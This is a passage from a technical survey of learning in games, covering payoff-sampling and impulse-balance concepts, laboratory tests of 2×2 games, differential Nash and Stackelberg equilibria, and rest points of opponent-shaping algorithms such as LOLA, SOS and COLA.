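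When p is small, w(p) is about 2p, because a rare cooperator has two chances to turn up in the trials of cooperation. Cooperation therefore spreads, and universal defection is unstable. Setting w(p) = p and dividing by p leaves

2p³ − 5p² + 5p − 1 = 0

The only real solution is about 0.261. The share of cooperators rises when it is below this level and falls when it is above, so the population settles at about 26% cooperation from any starting point except universal defection.

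At this rest point, a cooperator earns 0.78 a round on average and a defector earns 2.04. Some players still choose cooperation because two trials give a poor estimate of average payoffs. A player who always defected would earn more than one who followed the sampling rule, so the rest point is not an equilibrium between learning rules.

### When defection is unstable

*Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2020) gives the general condition for universal defection to be stable. Payoffs are rescaled so that each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1 + g and a lone cooperator gets −l. For k ≥ 2, universal defection is stable if l > 1/(k − 1) and unstable if l < 1/(k − 1).

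The proof starts from a population in which a very small share p cooperates. Nearly every trial is against a defector, and the only other event common enough to matter is meeting one cooperator during the k trials of cooperation. Cooperating then earns a total of 1 − (k − 1)l, while defecting earns 0. If the total from cooperating is positive, meeting one cooperator is enough for cooperation to win, which happens with probability about kp, more than p. If it is negative, cooperation wins only after meeting at least two cooperators, which is too rare to sustain it.

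The shared dilemma has g = 1 and l = 1/2. Trying cooperation k times earns a total of 3 if exactly one opponent cooperates, and trying defection k times against defectors earns k, so the two totals tie at three trials. If ties are split evenly, defection is still unstable with three trials, but cooperation settles at only about 13%. With four trials, cooperation dies out. In any prisoner's dilemma, enough trials make defection stable, whatever the population's starting point.

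Arigapudi and colleagues extend the argument to any strict symmetric equilibrium, meaning one where every other action is strictly worse. With two or more trials, each such equilibrium is stable only if the number of trials reaches a certain threshold. Suppose two players get 10 each if they both choose A, 3 each if they both choose B, and nothing otherwise. A population that plays B is unstable with two or three trials, because a single trial of A that meets another A earns 10, while three trials of B earn only 9. It is stable with four trials, because four trials of B earn 12.

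They also compare the model with 29 laboratory sessions in which strangers played a prisoner's dilemma once. The average cooperation rate was 37%. They say their predictions match this quite well, since with two or three trials the model predicts 24% to 33% when l is small enough. But the median l was 1, so at least 15 of the sessions had an l of 1 or more, where the model predicts no cooperation with two or three trials if ties are split evenly. Its average prediction over all 29 sessions is therefore at most about 16%.

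The pattern across sessions supports the model better than the average does. Cooperation fell as l rose but did not depend on g, whereas quantal response equilibrium predicts that cooperation falls as either rises. The two concepts can be impossible to tell apart in a single game, since quantal response with λ = 0.83 also predicts 26% cooperation in the shared dilemma.

### Twelve games in the laboratory

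Selten and Chmura tested the five concepts on 864 students in Bonn. The students played in 108 separate groups of eight, with four in Row's role and four in Column's. Each group played a single game for 200 rounds, and the computer matched the players at random in every round. The players knew both sides' payoffs and saw their opponent's choice after each round. Twelve groups played each of the six constant-sum games, and six groups played each of the six other games. Selten and Chmura scored each concept by the squared distance between its predictions and the frequencies of Up and Left in each group.

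They reported that impulse balance fitted best, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, quantal response and Nash equilibrium. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant.

The design also allowed a sharper test, because each constant-sum game was paired with a game that had the same best replies but different payoffs. For the game above, the paired game adds 4 to Row's payoffs in the Right column and to Column's payoffs in the Up row. Nash equilibrium, quantal response and action sampling all predict the same play in both games. But Up rose from 0.079 to 0.141 and Left fell from 0.690 to 0.564. Impulse balance correctly predicts the rise in Up but wrongly predicts that Left will rise too, and payoff sampling gets both directions wrong. None of the concepts explains both changes, even though some fit well on average.

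### The dispute over the ranking

In *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games: Comment*, Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) reanalysed the data and found computational errors. After correction, Nash equilibrium still had clearly the worst fit, but the other four concepts performed about equally well. They also argued that impulse balance has an advantage because it includes loss aversion. When they added loss aversion to the other three non-Nash concepts and applied them to an earlier matching pennies experiment, all three outperformed impulse balance.

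In *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games: Reply*, Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections but not the conclusion that the four concepts were equal. In their new tests, both sampling concepts fit better than quantal response across all the games, though action sampling's advantage was significant only at the 10% level. Impulse balance beat quantal response only in the games that were not constant-sum. They also found that counting losses double made Nash equilibrium and both sampling concepts fit the twelve games worse. Loss aversion alone therefore can't explain the success of impulse balance in those games, and the contrary result came from a single game.

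The fitted parameters are a more serious problem for prediction. Selten and Chmura's original estimate of λ was 8.84, but the estimates in the comment ranged from 0 to 3.62, depending on the experiment and on whether losses counted double. The best sample size ranged from 1 to 12 for action sampling and from 1 to 6 for payoff sampling. Selten and Chmura first chose seven for action sampling because people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, but a sample size of 12 fits the corrected data better. Impulse balance has no parameters to estimate, so it can be used to predict behaviour before anyone has played the game.

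### Do the learning stories hold up?

A concept can predict average play well even if people don't learn the way it assumes. In *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games*, Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012) turned these assumptions into explicit learning rules and simulated each rule 500 times on each of the same twelve games. Their impulse-matching rule chooses each action with a probability proportional to the sum of past impulses towards it. They compared it with action sampling and two established rules, reinforcement learning and self-tuning EWA (experience-weighted attraction). In reinforcement learning, an action's probability is proportional to the total payoff it has earned so far. Self-tuning EWA also counts the payoffs that other actions would have earned, and adjusts how quickly past payoffs lose weight. The table gives the results for the game above.

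| | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse matching | 0.063 | 0.574 |
| Action sampling | 0.095 | 0.710 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.121 | 0.345 |
| Self-tuning EWA | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| People | 0.079 | 0.690 |

All four rules are naive, but they lead to very different average play. The first two end up close to their stationary concepts. Reinforcement learning is known to converge to Nash equilibrium in constant-sum games of this size, but over 200 rounds it played Left with frequency 0.345, compared with 0.909 in equilibrium. A rest point may therefore be a poor predictor of play over any realistic period.

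Impulse matching came closest to people's average behaviour across the twelve games, but self-tuning EWA was best at predicting each person's next choice from their own history. Chmura and colleagues also tested a rule based on payoff sampling and one closer to the original impulse idea, in which a player has an impulse only after choosing the worse action. Both did worse than assuming that people repeat their last choice, and worse than assuming that they choose at random.

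Payoff sampling has also had some success in the centipede game, where two players take turns either to stop and take the larger share of a growing pot or to let the other player decide. Reasoning backward from the last move implies that the first player should stop at once, but people usually don't. Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019) showed in *Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics and Cooperation in the Centipede Game* that if players test each strategy once, most play continues until close to the end. If they test each strategy many times, play cycles instead of settling down.

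### Opponents who anticipate the rule

Each of these concepts except Nash equilibrium starts from a particular naive rule for how a player's frequencies respond to the other player's. An opponent who knows the rule can exploit that response. In the game above, if Column follows impulse balance and Row plays Up with probability p, Column plays Left with probability (1 − p)/(1 + 9p). If Row takes this into account, its best choice is to play Up 4.5% of the time, which raises the probability of Left to 68%. Row then earns 9.21 a round, compared with 9.18 at impulse balance. The gain is small, but both predicted frequencies change even though the payoffs and Column's rule stay the same.

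The gain can be much larger in the shared dilemma. Suppose Column tries cooperation twice, then defection twice, and then plays the better action for 20 rounds before testing again. Row is its only opponent and knows this schedule. Row cooperates in one of the two trials of cooperation and defects in the other 23 rounds. Column's trials yield a total of 3 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it cooperates for the next 20 rounds. It therefore cooperates 92% of the time and earns about 0.2 a round, while Row earns about 4.6. Payoff sampling excludes this by assuming that each trial is against a new random opponent.

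Random matching also made teaching difficult in Selten and Chmura's experiment. They warn that people may behave very differently when the same two players face each other repeatedly. Their concepts might still work for learning-aware agents in the large anonymous populations that Fudenberg and Levine describe.

For a fixed pair of players, extending these concepts requires a description of how each player models the other's learning. If only Row anticipates, Column's naive rule provides that description, as in the two examples. If both anticipate, they face the same regress as two LOLA learners. The payoffs and a sample size then no longer determine a prediction, and two anticipating rules that behave identically against naive opponents may settle at different frequencies when they play each other.

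## Stable fixed points, differential Nash and differential Stackelberg equilibria

A naive learner with continuous parameters, such as neural network weights, moves down the slope of its own loss (the negative of its payoff) without comparing whole strategies. Several solution concepts for such learners are therefore defined using only the game's behavior near a point. Some require that no player could gain from a small move, while others require that learners who start nearby end up at the point, and a point can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

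### Local definitions

Player 1 chooses x to lower its loss f₁(x, y), and player 2 chooses y to lower f₂(x, y). A critical point is a pair (x, y) at which ∂f₁/∂x and ∂f₂/∂y are both zero. Critical points are rest points of naive learning, meaning that naive learners who start at one stay there. The game Jacobian J describes how these two slopes change nearby. Its first row contains the derivatives of ∂f₁/∂x with respect to x and y, and its second row those of ∂f₂/∂y. The diagonal entries are the curvature of each player's loss in its own variable, and the other two entries measure how much each player's slope changes when the other player moves.

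A critical point is

- a differential Nash equilibrium if both players' own curvatures are positive;
- an attracting rest point if all eigenvalues of J have positive real parts;
- a stable fixed point if J is invertible and its symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2, is positive semidefinite.

(If a player has several parameters, its curvature is a matrix, which must be positive definite.)

Ratliff, Burden and Sastry (2014) proved in *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* that at a differential Nash equilibrium, any small enough change by one player alone raises that player's loss. If the eigenvalue condition holds and both players learn naively, they converge to the point, provided they start close enough and take small enough steps. If the symmetric part of J is positive definite, each small enough step also takes them closer to the point. A stable fixed point only has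 to meet the weaker, semidefinite version of this condition.

Authors use "stable fixed point" in different senses. The definition above comes from Letcher and colleagues, who relaxed an earlier one that required a positive semidefinite symmetric part throughout a neighbourhood. The earlier definition guaranteed a local Nash equilibrium, but the relaxed one does not. For example, with losses xy − x⁴ and −xy, the origin is a stable fixed point, yet player 1 gains by moving x in either direction. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, notes that the term usually refers to the eigenvalue condition, and calls a point a strict minimum if the symmetric part is positive definite. With only one player, J is symmetric, and for invertible J all these conditions hold at the same points.

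A differential Stackelberg equilibrium adds an order of play. One player, the leader, expects the other, the follower, to reply to its choice. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, introduced the concept, and Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2020), in *Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, spelled out its conditions in full. The follower's own slope must be zero and its own curvature positive, so that its choice is a local best reply. Near such a point, the follower's reply is a smooth function r(x). The leader's loss after the reply, f₁(x, r(x)), must also have zero slope and positive curvature in x. That slope is

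∂f₁/∂x + (∂f₁/∂y) r′(x), where r′(x) = −(∂²f₂/∂x∂y) / (∂²f₂/∂y²)

Because of the extra term, a differential Stackelberg equilibrium need not be a critical point. Fiez and colleagues' 2019 paper gives an example with two firms whose unit costs are 5 and 2, where the market price is 100 minus total output. In the Nash equilibrium, the firms produce about 30.7 and 33.7 units and earn about 940 and 1,133. If firm 1 leads, it produces 46 units, firm 2 cuts its output to 26, and they earn 1,058 and 676. Naive learners would not stay there, because firm 1, taking firm 2's output as given, would gain about 23 per unit from a small cut in production.

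### Four cases that separate the definitions

A simple family of games shows how the definitions differ. Let

f₁ = ax²/2 + bxy and f₂ = dy²/2 + cxy

The slopes are ax + by and cx + dy, so the origin is a critical point and J has rows (a, b) and (c, d). If player 1 leads and d is positive, player 2's best reply is y = −cx/d. Substituting this into f₁ gives the leader a loss of (a − 2bc/d)x²/2. The definitions then become:

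| Concept | Condition at the origin |
|---|---|
| Differential Nash | a > 0 and d > 0 |
| Attracting rest point | a + d > 0 and ad > bc |
| Stable fixed point | a ≥ 0, d ≥ 0, ad ≥ ((b + c)/2)² and ad ≠ bc |
| Differential Stackelberg, player 1 leading | d > 0 and a − 2bc/d > 0 |

Four choices of the numbers give four different combinations.

| (a, b, c, d) | Differential Nash | Attracting | Stable fixed point | Differential Stackelberg |
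|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 2, 1) | Yes | No | No | No |
| (−0.5, 2, −2, 1) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| (1, 1, 1, 1.5) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| (1, 1, 1, 3) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With (1, 2, 2, 1), neither player can gain by leaving the origin if the other stays there. But if x is slightly positive and y slightly negative, each player's displacement gives the other a reason to move further out. From (0.1, −0.1), with a learning rate of 0.1, every step moves both players 10% further out. Only learners who start exactly on the line x = y converge to the origin. Both players also benefit from leaving along the line y = −x, where each has a loss of −1.5x². Letcher and colleagues use a similar game, in which both players have loss xy, to argue that Nash equilibrium is the wrong target for learners.

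With (−0.5, 2, −2, 1), the origin is a local maximum of player 1's loss in x. If player 2 stayed at zero, player 1 could lower its loss by 0.25x² by moving from zero to x. But player 2's best reply is y = 2x, which leaves player 1 with a loss of 3.75x². That reply works like a sanction in conflict analysis. Naive learners don't foresee the sanction, but they still spiral into the origin if they share a learning rate below 1/7.

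Player 2 has to respond quickly enough for this to work. If it learns τ times as fast as player 1, the second row of J is multiplied by τ, and the sum of the diagonal entries becomes −0.5 + τ. The origin therefore repels if player 2 learns less than half as fast as player 1. Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) proved in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* that, for two players with one parameter each, an attracting differential Nash equilibrium stays stable at every ratio of learning speeds, while any attracting point that is not a Nash equilibrium becomes unstable at some ratio. With more parameters per player, even an attracting Nash equilibrium can become unstable.

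The cases (1, 1, 1, 1.5) and (1, 1, 1, 3) differ only in d, which determines how strongly player 2 responds to x. When d is 1.5, player 2 replies with −2x/3, which gives player 1 a loss of −x²/6. A leader would therefore move away from the origin, although naive learners converge to it. When d is 3, player 2 replies with only −x/3, which gives player 1 a loss of x²/6, so a leader would stay at the origin.

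The game Jacobian does not always determine whether a point is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. For example, suppose we add y²/2 to player 1's loss in the case (1, 1, 1, 1.5). The Jacobian stays the same and naive learners behave exactly as before, because player 1 does not control y. But a leader can influence y through the follower's reply. Its loss after that reply changes from −x²/6 to x²/18, so the origin becomes a differential Stackelberg equilibrium.

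Attraction and stability in Letcher and colleagues' sense differ because of the way players push each other around in circles. The quantity ad − bc, which must be positive for attraction, can be written as

ad − ((b + c)/2)² + ((b − c)/2)²

The last term measures this rotation. It always helps attraction, but the definition of a stable fixed point does not include it. With (1, 4, 0, 1), the origin attracts naive learners and is a differential Nash equilibrium, yet it is not a stable fixed point, because learners who start at (1, −1) first move further from the origin.

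Naive learners can also spiral away from a stable fixed point, as they do from the origin in the game with losses xy and −xy. Letcher and colleagues deliberately chose a definition that includes this point, which they consider worth converging to. Their concept is therefore better read as a goal for designers of learning algorithms than as a prediction of what naive learners will do.

### Learning with a leader and a follower

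Fiez and colleagues also designed a learning process that can reach differential Stackelberg equilibria. The follower is naive, while the leader descends the slope that includes the follower's expected reply. (The extra term has the same form as LOLA's shaping term, with the inverse of the follower's curvature in place of a step size.) Both players may have only noisy estimates of their slopes. Fiez and colleagues proved convergence under these assumptions:

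- The slopes change smoothly, the leader's slope is bounded, and the noise averages out to zero.
- Each player's step sizes shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite and fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.
- The leader's step size becomes vanishingly small relative to the follower's, as with 1/k and 1/k^(2/3) at step k.
- If the leader stood still at any x, the follower would converge to a single reply r(x) from any starting point, and r does not change too steeply.
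- If the follower always replied instantly, the leader would converge to a single point x* from any starting point.

If the parameters also stay bounded, they converge to (x*, r(x*)) with probability 1. In zero-sum games, this limit is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. A local version of the theorem needs the last two conditions only near a given differential Stackelberg equilibrium, but the players must start close to it. The assumption about x* already implies that the leader would reach x* if the follower replied instantly. The theorem adds that the leader still reaches x* when the follower learns gradually from noisy data.

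The players' relative learning speeds matter because the leader's slope is correct only if the follower has nearly finished responding. For example, the origin is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium when (a, b, c, d) = (−6, 2, −2, 1). If both players learn at the same speed, the leader moves away from the origin faster than the follower can catch up, so the origin is unstable. It becomes stable when the follower learns more than twice as fast as the leader.

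Learning at equal speeds can also converge to a point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium. With (5, 3, −1, −1), the follower is at a local maximum of its own loss at the origin. Leader–follower learning converges there at equal speeds, but not if the follower is more than twice as fast. Fiez and colleagues warn that outside zero-sum games, convergence does not imply that the players have found a Stackelberg equilibrium.

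A player that learns slowly does not necessarily behave like a leader. In the case (1, 1, 1, 1.5), suppose both players are naive and player 2 replies almost instantly. Player 1's slope is then x − 2x/3 = x/3, so it still moves towards the origin, whereas a leader would move away from it. In zero-sum games, however, a naive player facing a fast opponent does behave like a leader. Once the follower has replied, the slope of its loss in y is zero, so the slope of the leader's loss in y is also zero, and the extra term in the leader's slope disappears.

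This makes ordinary gradient learning with unequal speeds a practical method for zero-sum games. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) shows that a finite ratio of speeds is enough, so the leader's relative speed need not shrink to zero. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) also gives a local guarantee that learners who start close to a differential Stackelberg equilibrium approach it exponentially fast, given a suitable step size and speed ratio.

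Fiez and colleagues proved that every differential Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is also a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. The converse is false. They also studied a small example of a generative adversarial network, which trains a generator to produce realistic data and a discriminator to tell its output from real data. Both naive learning and leader–follower learning ended near points that met the Stackelberg conditions but not the Nash conditions, yet the generator performed well. If only Nash equilibria counted as successes, both runs would have been classed as failures.

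When players learn by experimenting, one can become the leader just by adjusting much more slowly than the other, even outside zero-sum games. *Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Ratto, Williams and colleagues, 2026) studies players who constantly vary their own parameter and observe how their cost changes, without knowing any formulas. If the follower adjusts much faster than the leader, the costs the leader observes already include the follower's reply. The same learning rules lead close to a Nash or a Stackelberg equilibrium, depending only on how their speeds are scaled. The proof for the Stackelberg case assumes that the follower always has a unique best reply and that the leader's cost after that reply has a single minimum.

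Designers sometimes assign the leader and follower roles themselves. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) fine-tunes language models with a leader policy and a follower policy, and gives the follower the larger step size. The two policies can share parameters, with a prompt template to distinguish their roles. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) uses the same arrangement and shows how the follower's remaining error directly distorts the costs the leader uses.

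### What a local test can miss

Local tests check only small deviations. Suppose that in the case (1, 1, 1, 3), player 1's loss also includes −x⁴, with x restricted to between −1 and 1. The origin still passes every test in the table, but if y stays at zero, player 1 can lower its loss by moving x further than about 0.71 in either direction. Learners who take small steps will not discover this, but a designer who chooses x afresh might. The local Stackelberg definition also assumes that the follower's best reply changes smoothly as the leader moves, when it could jump to a distant point after a small move.

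Ratliff and colleagues defend local tests on practical grounds. Checking for a Nash equilibrium means comparing losses across a whole set of alternatives, which they call "generally intractable", while the local conditions need only derivatives at one point. *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025) gives a similar reason for settling for local equilibria among several leaders who hold conjectures about each other. Computing a global equilibrium can require a lot of computation, and existing methods don't account for how the players learn.

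A game may also have no point that satisfies any of the local definitions. In the single-round shared dilemma, the slope of each player's loss is never zero, so there is no critical point, although naive learners still settle at mutual defection. Applying a local concept here would require separate conditions for boundary points.

Fiez and colleagues note that global Stackelberg equilibria exist in a broader class of games than pure Nash equilibria, because they don't require convex losses. But some Stackelberg equilibria are not differential Stackelberg equilibria. If the leader's loss is xy and the follower's is −xy, the origin is a Stackelberg equilibrium, but it fails the differential test because the follower's loss has zero curvature in its own action. Such cases are rare among zero-sum games, in the sense that almost any small change to the losses removes them. According to Letcher,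 other games have critical points but no acceptable ones. Letcher also shows that the region from which learners converge to a strict minimum may be so small that randomly initialised learners almost always miss it.

Whether an equilibrium exists can also depend on the game's exact parameter values. In an example from Ratliff and colleagues, two people in adjoining rooms choose their temperatures, with (a, b, c, d) = (1, −1, −1, 1). Every pair of equal temperatures is a differential Nash equilibrium. Adding a tiny multiple of one person's temperature to that person's loss removes all of these equilibria. This cannot happen if the Jacobian at an equilibrium is invertible, because any sufficiently similar game then has an equilibrium nearby.

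That protection does not make the equilibrium attracting. Ratliff and colleagues add a planner who wants both rooms at a target temperature and changes each person's loss by adding k/2 times the squared distance from the target. For any k between −1 and 0, the target is a differential Nash equilibrium, but two people who start slightly above it will drift further up together. If k is positive, they converge to it.

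The definition of a Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the leader and follower have already been chosen. With (−0.5, 2, −2, 1), the origin is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium if player 1 leads, but not if player 2 does, because player 1, as follower, would be at a local maximum of its own loss. When the follower's best reply is always unique, a leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, so both players may want to lead. In the market with two firms, firm 2 would produce 50.5 units as leader and earn about 1,275, while firm 1 would earn about 495. If both firms produced their leader's quantity, the price would fall to 3.5, firm 1 would lose 69, and firm 2 would earn only about 76.

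## Rest points of learning rules that anticipate learning

Changing naive learners' learning rates does not move their rest points, which are the critical points of the game. Adding LOLA's shaping term can move the rest points, because the term may be nonzero where the naive gradients are zero. Two LOLA learners can therefore come to rest at a point that is not critical.

### The tandem game

Letcher and colleagues invented the tandem game to show this. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite directions and put forces x and y into their pedals, with negative numbers for pedalling backwards. They move together only if x is close to −y, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses are

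L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

Let s = x + y. The slope of each player's loss with respect to its own variable is 2(s − 1), so the critical points form the line s = 1. The two losses sum to zero everywhere on this line, and each player's loss is 0 at the symmetric point. Even naive learners settle where s is too large, since each could have a loss of −0.25 at s = 1/2.

Now suppose both players use LOLA with a lookahead rate of α, which is also their own learning rate. Player 1 predicts that y will change by −2α(s − 1), and each unit of y adds about 2s to its loss. To first order, it therefore expects a loss of

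s² − 2x − 4αs(s − 1)

The slope of this expression in x is

2(s − 1) − 4α(s − 1) − 4αs

The three terms are the naive slope, the anticipation term, which corrects for player 2's coming move, and the shaping term. Setting the sum to zero gives

s = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α)

At α = 0.1, the players rest on the line s = 4/3. At the symmetric point on this line, each player loses s² − s = 4/9 instead of 0. The line of rest points attracts the players only if α is below 1/4.

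On the line s = 1, the first two terms vanish but the shaping term is −4α, so both players push harder. With α = 0.1, each raises its force by 0.04 while predicting that the other will stay still. At s = 4/3, each predicts in every round that the other will retreat by about 0.067, which never happens. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant", because each player tries to make the other yield without accounting for the other doing the same. The outcome would not count as a subjective equilibrium, because what happens contradicts the players' predictions, which LOLA has no way of revising.

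### LookAhead and Stable Opponent Shaping

LookAhead keeps the naive and anticipation terms and drops the shaping term. Letcher and colleagues named the method, which Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser had published in 2010. They justify dropping the shaping term by pointing out that an opponent cannot respond to a player's new parameters until the following step. In the tandem game, the LookAhead slope is 2(1 − 2α)(s − 1), so the rest points are again on the line s = 1 unless α = 1/2. The anticipation term is built from the other players' naive slopes, so it vanishes at every critical point of any game.

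In the game with losses xy and −xy, naive learners spiral away from the origin, but each LookAhead step multiplies the squared distance from it by 1 − α² + α⁴, which is less than 1 for any α below 1. Letcher and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently small α, LookAhead learners converge to a stable fixed point if they start close enough to it, and almost never converge to a strict saddle if they start at random near it. A strict saddle is a critical point where the game Jacobian has an eigenvalue with a negative real part. However, because LookAhead learners lack the shaping term, they can't influence each other's learning, and they mostly defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

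Stable Opponent Shaping, or SOS, puts the shaping term back but multiplies it by a factor p between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every step. Two rules limit p:

- The resulting step must not point against the LookAhead step.
- When the naive slopes are small, p can be no larger than the square of their combined size.

The first rule ensures that, for small α, SOS can converge only to a critical point. The second makes SOS behave almost exactly like LookAhead near a critical point, so SOS has the same two local guarantees. In 300 runs of the tandem game at α = 0.1, losses averaged 0 with SOS and 4/9 with LOLA. SOS learned tit-for-tat in the repeated dilemma about as well as LOLA.

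These convergence theorems assume that the game Jacobian is invertible. In the tandem game it is not, because all four of its entries are 2. The theorems therefore do not cover the game that motivated SOS, although Letcher and colleagues still call its points on s = 1 stable fixed points. SOS also limits what shaping can do. It can steer learners from one critical point towards another, but it cannot make them settle anywhere else. This matters little in the repeated dilemma, where mutual tit-for-tat is already an equilibrium between patient players. In the tandem game, however, SOS learners cannot settle at s = 1/2, although both would be better off there.

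### Neither Nash nor Stackelberg

The LOLA rest points in the tandem game are not Nash equilibria. At s = 4/3, either player could reduce its push by 1/3 and lower its loss by 1/9 if the other player's push stayed the same. The rest points are not Stackelberg equilibria either, because the game has none. A follower would always choose y so that s = 1, leaving the leader with a loss of 1 − 2x, which the leader could lower without limit by increasing x.

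Fiez and colleagues consider a LOLA learner playing against a naive learner. The LOLA learner has the same rest points as a Stackelberg leader if α equals the inverse of the follower's curvature.

In the market with two firms whose costs are 5 and 2, if firm 1 uses LOLA and firm 2 is naive, firm 1 comes to rest at an output of 46/(1.5 − α). This is 30.7 at α = 0 (the Nash equilibrium), 32.9 at α = 0.1, and 46 at α = 1/2 (the Stackelberg equilibrium). At α = 3/4, firm 1's output is 61.3, and its profit has fallen back to 940, the same as in the Nash equilibrium.

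In the tandem game, a LOLA learner and a naive learner have no rest point in common, because the naive learner stops only at s = 1, where the LOLA learner keeps moving. At α = 0.1, s settles at 1.125, while x keeps rising and y falling by 0.025 a step. Each step lowers the LOLA learner's loss by 0.05 and raises the naive learner's by the same amount.

Hutter found in simulations that LOLA exploits SOS in this game too. Two SOS learners do better than two LOLA learners, but LOLA is the better choice against either algorithm, so two designers choosing between them face a prisoner's dilemma. A pair of SOS learners is therefore not an equilibrium between learning rules, even though SOS has better rest points in this game.

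### Predictions that agree with each other

LOLA's false predictions seem an obvious cause of its poor rest points, and researchers had suspected them. *COLA* tests this idea by requiring the players' predictions to be consistent. Let f₁ and f₂ be the updates the two players actually make at each point (x, y). They are consistent if

f₁ = −α ∇₁[L₁(x, y + f₂)] and f₂ = −α ∇₂[L₂(x + f₁, y)]

where each derivative includes the effect of a player's parameter on the other's update. Each player then shapes the other's real update and not an imagined naive one. The COLA algorithm trains neural networks to satisfy these equations approximately.

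Consistency does not restore the ordinary rest points. *COLA* gives exact solutions for the tandem game in which the updates are linear in x and y. In the one that converges, the players rest at

s = (1 + √(1 + 8α))/2

At α = 0.1 this is about 1.17, and each player loses 2α, or 0.2, at the symmetric point. Each now correctly predicts that the other will stay put, and that if it pushed one unit harder, the other would retreat by about 0.15 on its next step. This retreat is enough to make pushing beyond s = 1 attractive. False predictions therefore account for only about half of LOLA's displacement from the line s = 1, and shaping accounts for the rest.

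The consistency equations can also have more than one solution. The tandem game has a second linear solution with a rest line at s = −0.17, though learners that start anywhere else move away from that line. Consistency does help in the game with losses xy and −xy, where the linear solution converges to the origin at every lookahead rate α, while LOLA and SOS diverge when α is above 1.

Economists have studied a similar condition since the 1920s under the name "conjectural variations". A firm's conjecture is how it expects its rival's choice to vary with its own. *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium* (Calderone, Chasnov et al., 2023) defines an equilibrium in which each player chooses the best action given its conjecture, and each conjecture matches the other player's actual reply rule. These players consider the other's complete reply, whereas COLA's players consider only the next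 learning step.

For example, suppose two firms have no costs, and each one's price is 84 minus its own output and minus 0.8 times its rival's. This is a case of the model in Leppänen's *Evolutionarily stable conjectures and other regarding preferences in duopoly games* (2017). In the Nash equilibrium, each firm takes the other's output as given, produces 30 and earns 900. Now suppose each firm expects its rival to cut output by 0.5 for every extra unit it produces itself. A firm with this conjecture does respond to its rival that way, so the conjecture is consistent. Each firm then produces 35 and earns 735. As in the tandem game, both players correctly expect the other to back down, and both end up worse off.

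Players might arrive at consistent conjectures by repeatedly updating them. Calderone and colleagues study a process in which each player changes its conjecture to match its opponent's best reply under the opponent's current conjecture. In the example, a player who starts by expecting no response would next expect a cut of 0.4, then 0.476, then 0.494, approaching 0.5.

Natural selection among firms could also lead to consistent conjectures. According to Leppänen, the consistent conjecture is evolutionarily stable if the most profitable conjectures spread through a very large population. But this result assumes that firms maximise only their own profit. If they also care about their rivals' profits, whether out of altruism or spite, the evolutionarily stable conjecture changes while the consistent one stays the same.

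A consistent equilibrium may also fail to exist. The tandem game has none with linear conjectures. A player's best choice keeps s constant, so it retreats by one unit for every unit the other advances. A player who knew the other would respond this way would have no reason to stop advancing. COLA learners can still reach a rest point because each step offsets only part of the other's advance, but that point goes to infinity as α grows. *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* points out that even some two-firm markets may have no consistent conjectures of a simple mathematical form.

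### Lookahead rates and parameters

The table compares the rest points of the tandem game when both players use the same rule.

| Learning rule | x + y at rest | Value at α = 0.1 | Loss for each at the symmetric point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, LookAhead or SOS | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| COLA, convergent linear solution | (1 + √(1 + 8α))/2 | 1.171 | 0.200 |
| LOLA without the anticipation term | 1/(1 − 2α) | 1.250 | 0.313 |
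| LOLA without approximation | (1 − 2α + 4α²)/(1 − 2α)² | 1.313 | 0.410 |
| LOLA, first-order, with both terms | (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α) | 1.333 | 0.444 |

Foerster and colleagues originally used the version without the anticipation term, and Hutter used the one without approximation. For small α, all the shaping rules rest at about 1 + 2α, so their differences matter mainly at larger α.

Making α very small would bring all of them close to the ordinary rest points. Letcher and colleagues reject this because learning would become very slow. That objection applies only if the learning rate must equal the lookahead rate, and a designer could set the two separately. More seriously, a small lookahead rate also removes the benefits of shaping. When *COLA* compared several algorithms in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all of them learned to defect at low lookahead rates. At a high rate, COLA learners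 came close to the best total payoff. In Chicken at high rates, LOLA learners crashed if they used the first-order approximation and swerved if they did not.

People's behaviour can depend on a machine's learning rule in a similar way. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports three experiments, each with 20 participants and the same two cost functions. People moved a mouse or touched a screen to minimise a cost that also depended on a machine's hidden action. When the machine followed its own gradient, play was close to the Nash equilibrium if the machine adapted slowly and close to a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the human if it adapted quickly. Chasnov and colleagues note that the machine's speed would not have mattered here if the people had also been following gradients. When the machine instead estimated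 how the person would respond and replied to that estimate, its reply rule moved significantly towards the consistent equilibrium, but the shift in actions was not significant. When the machine adjusted its reply rule to lower its own cost, play moved to the machine's preferred outcome.

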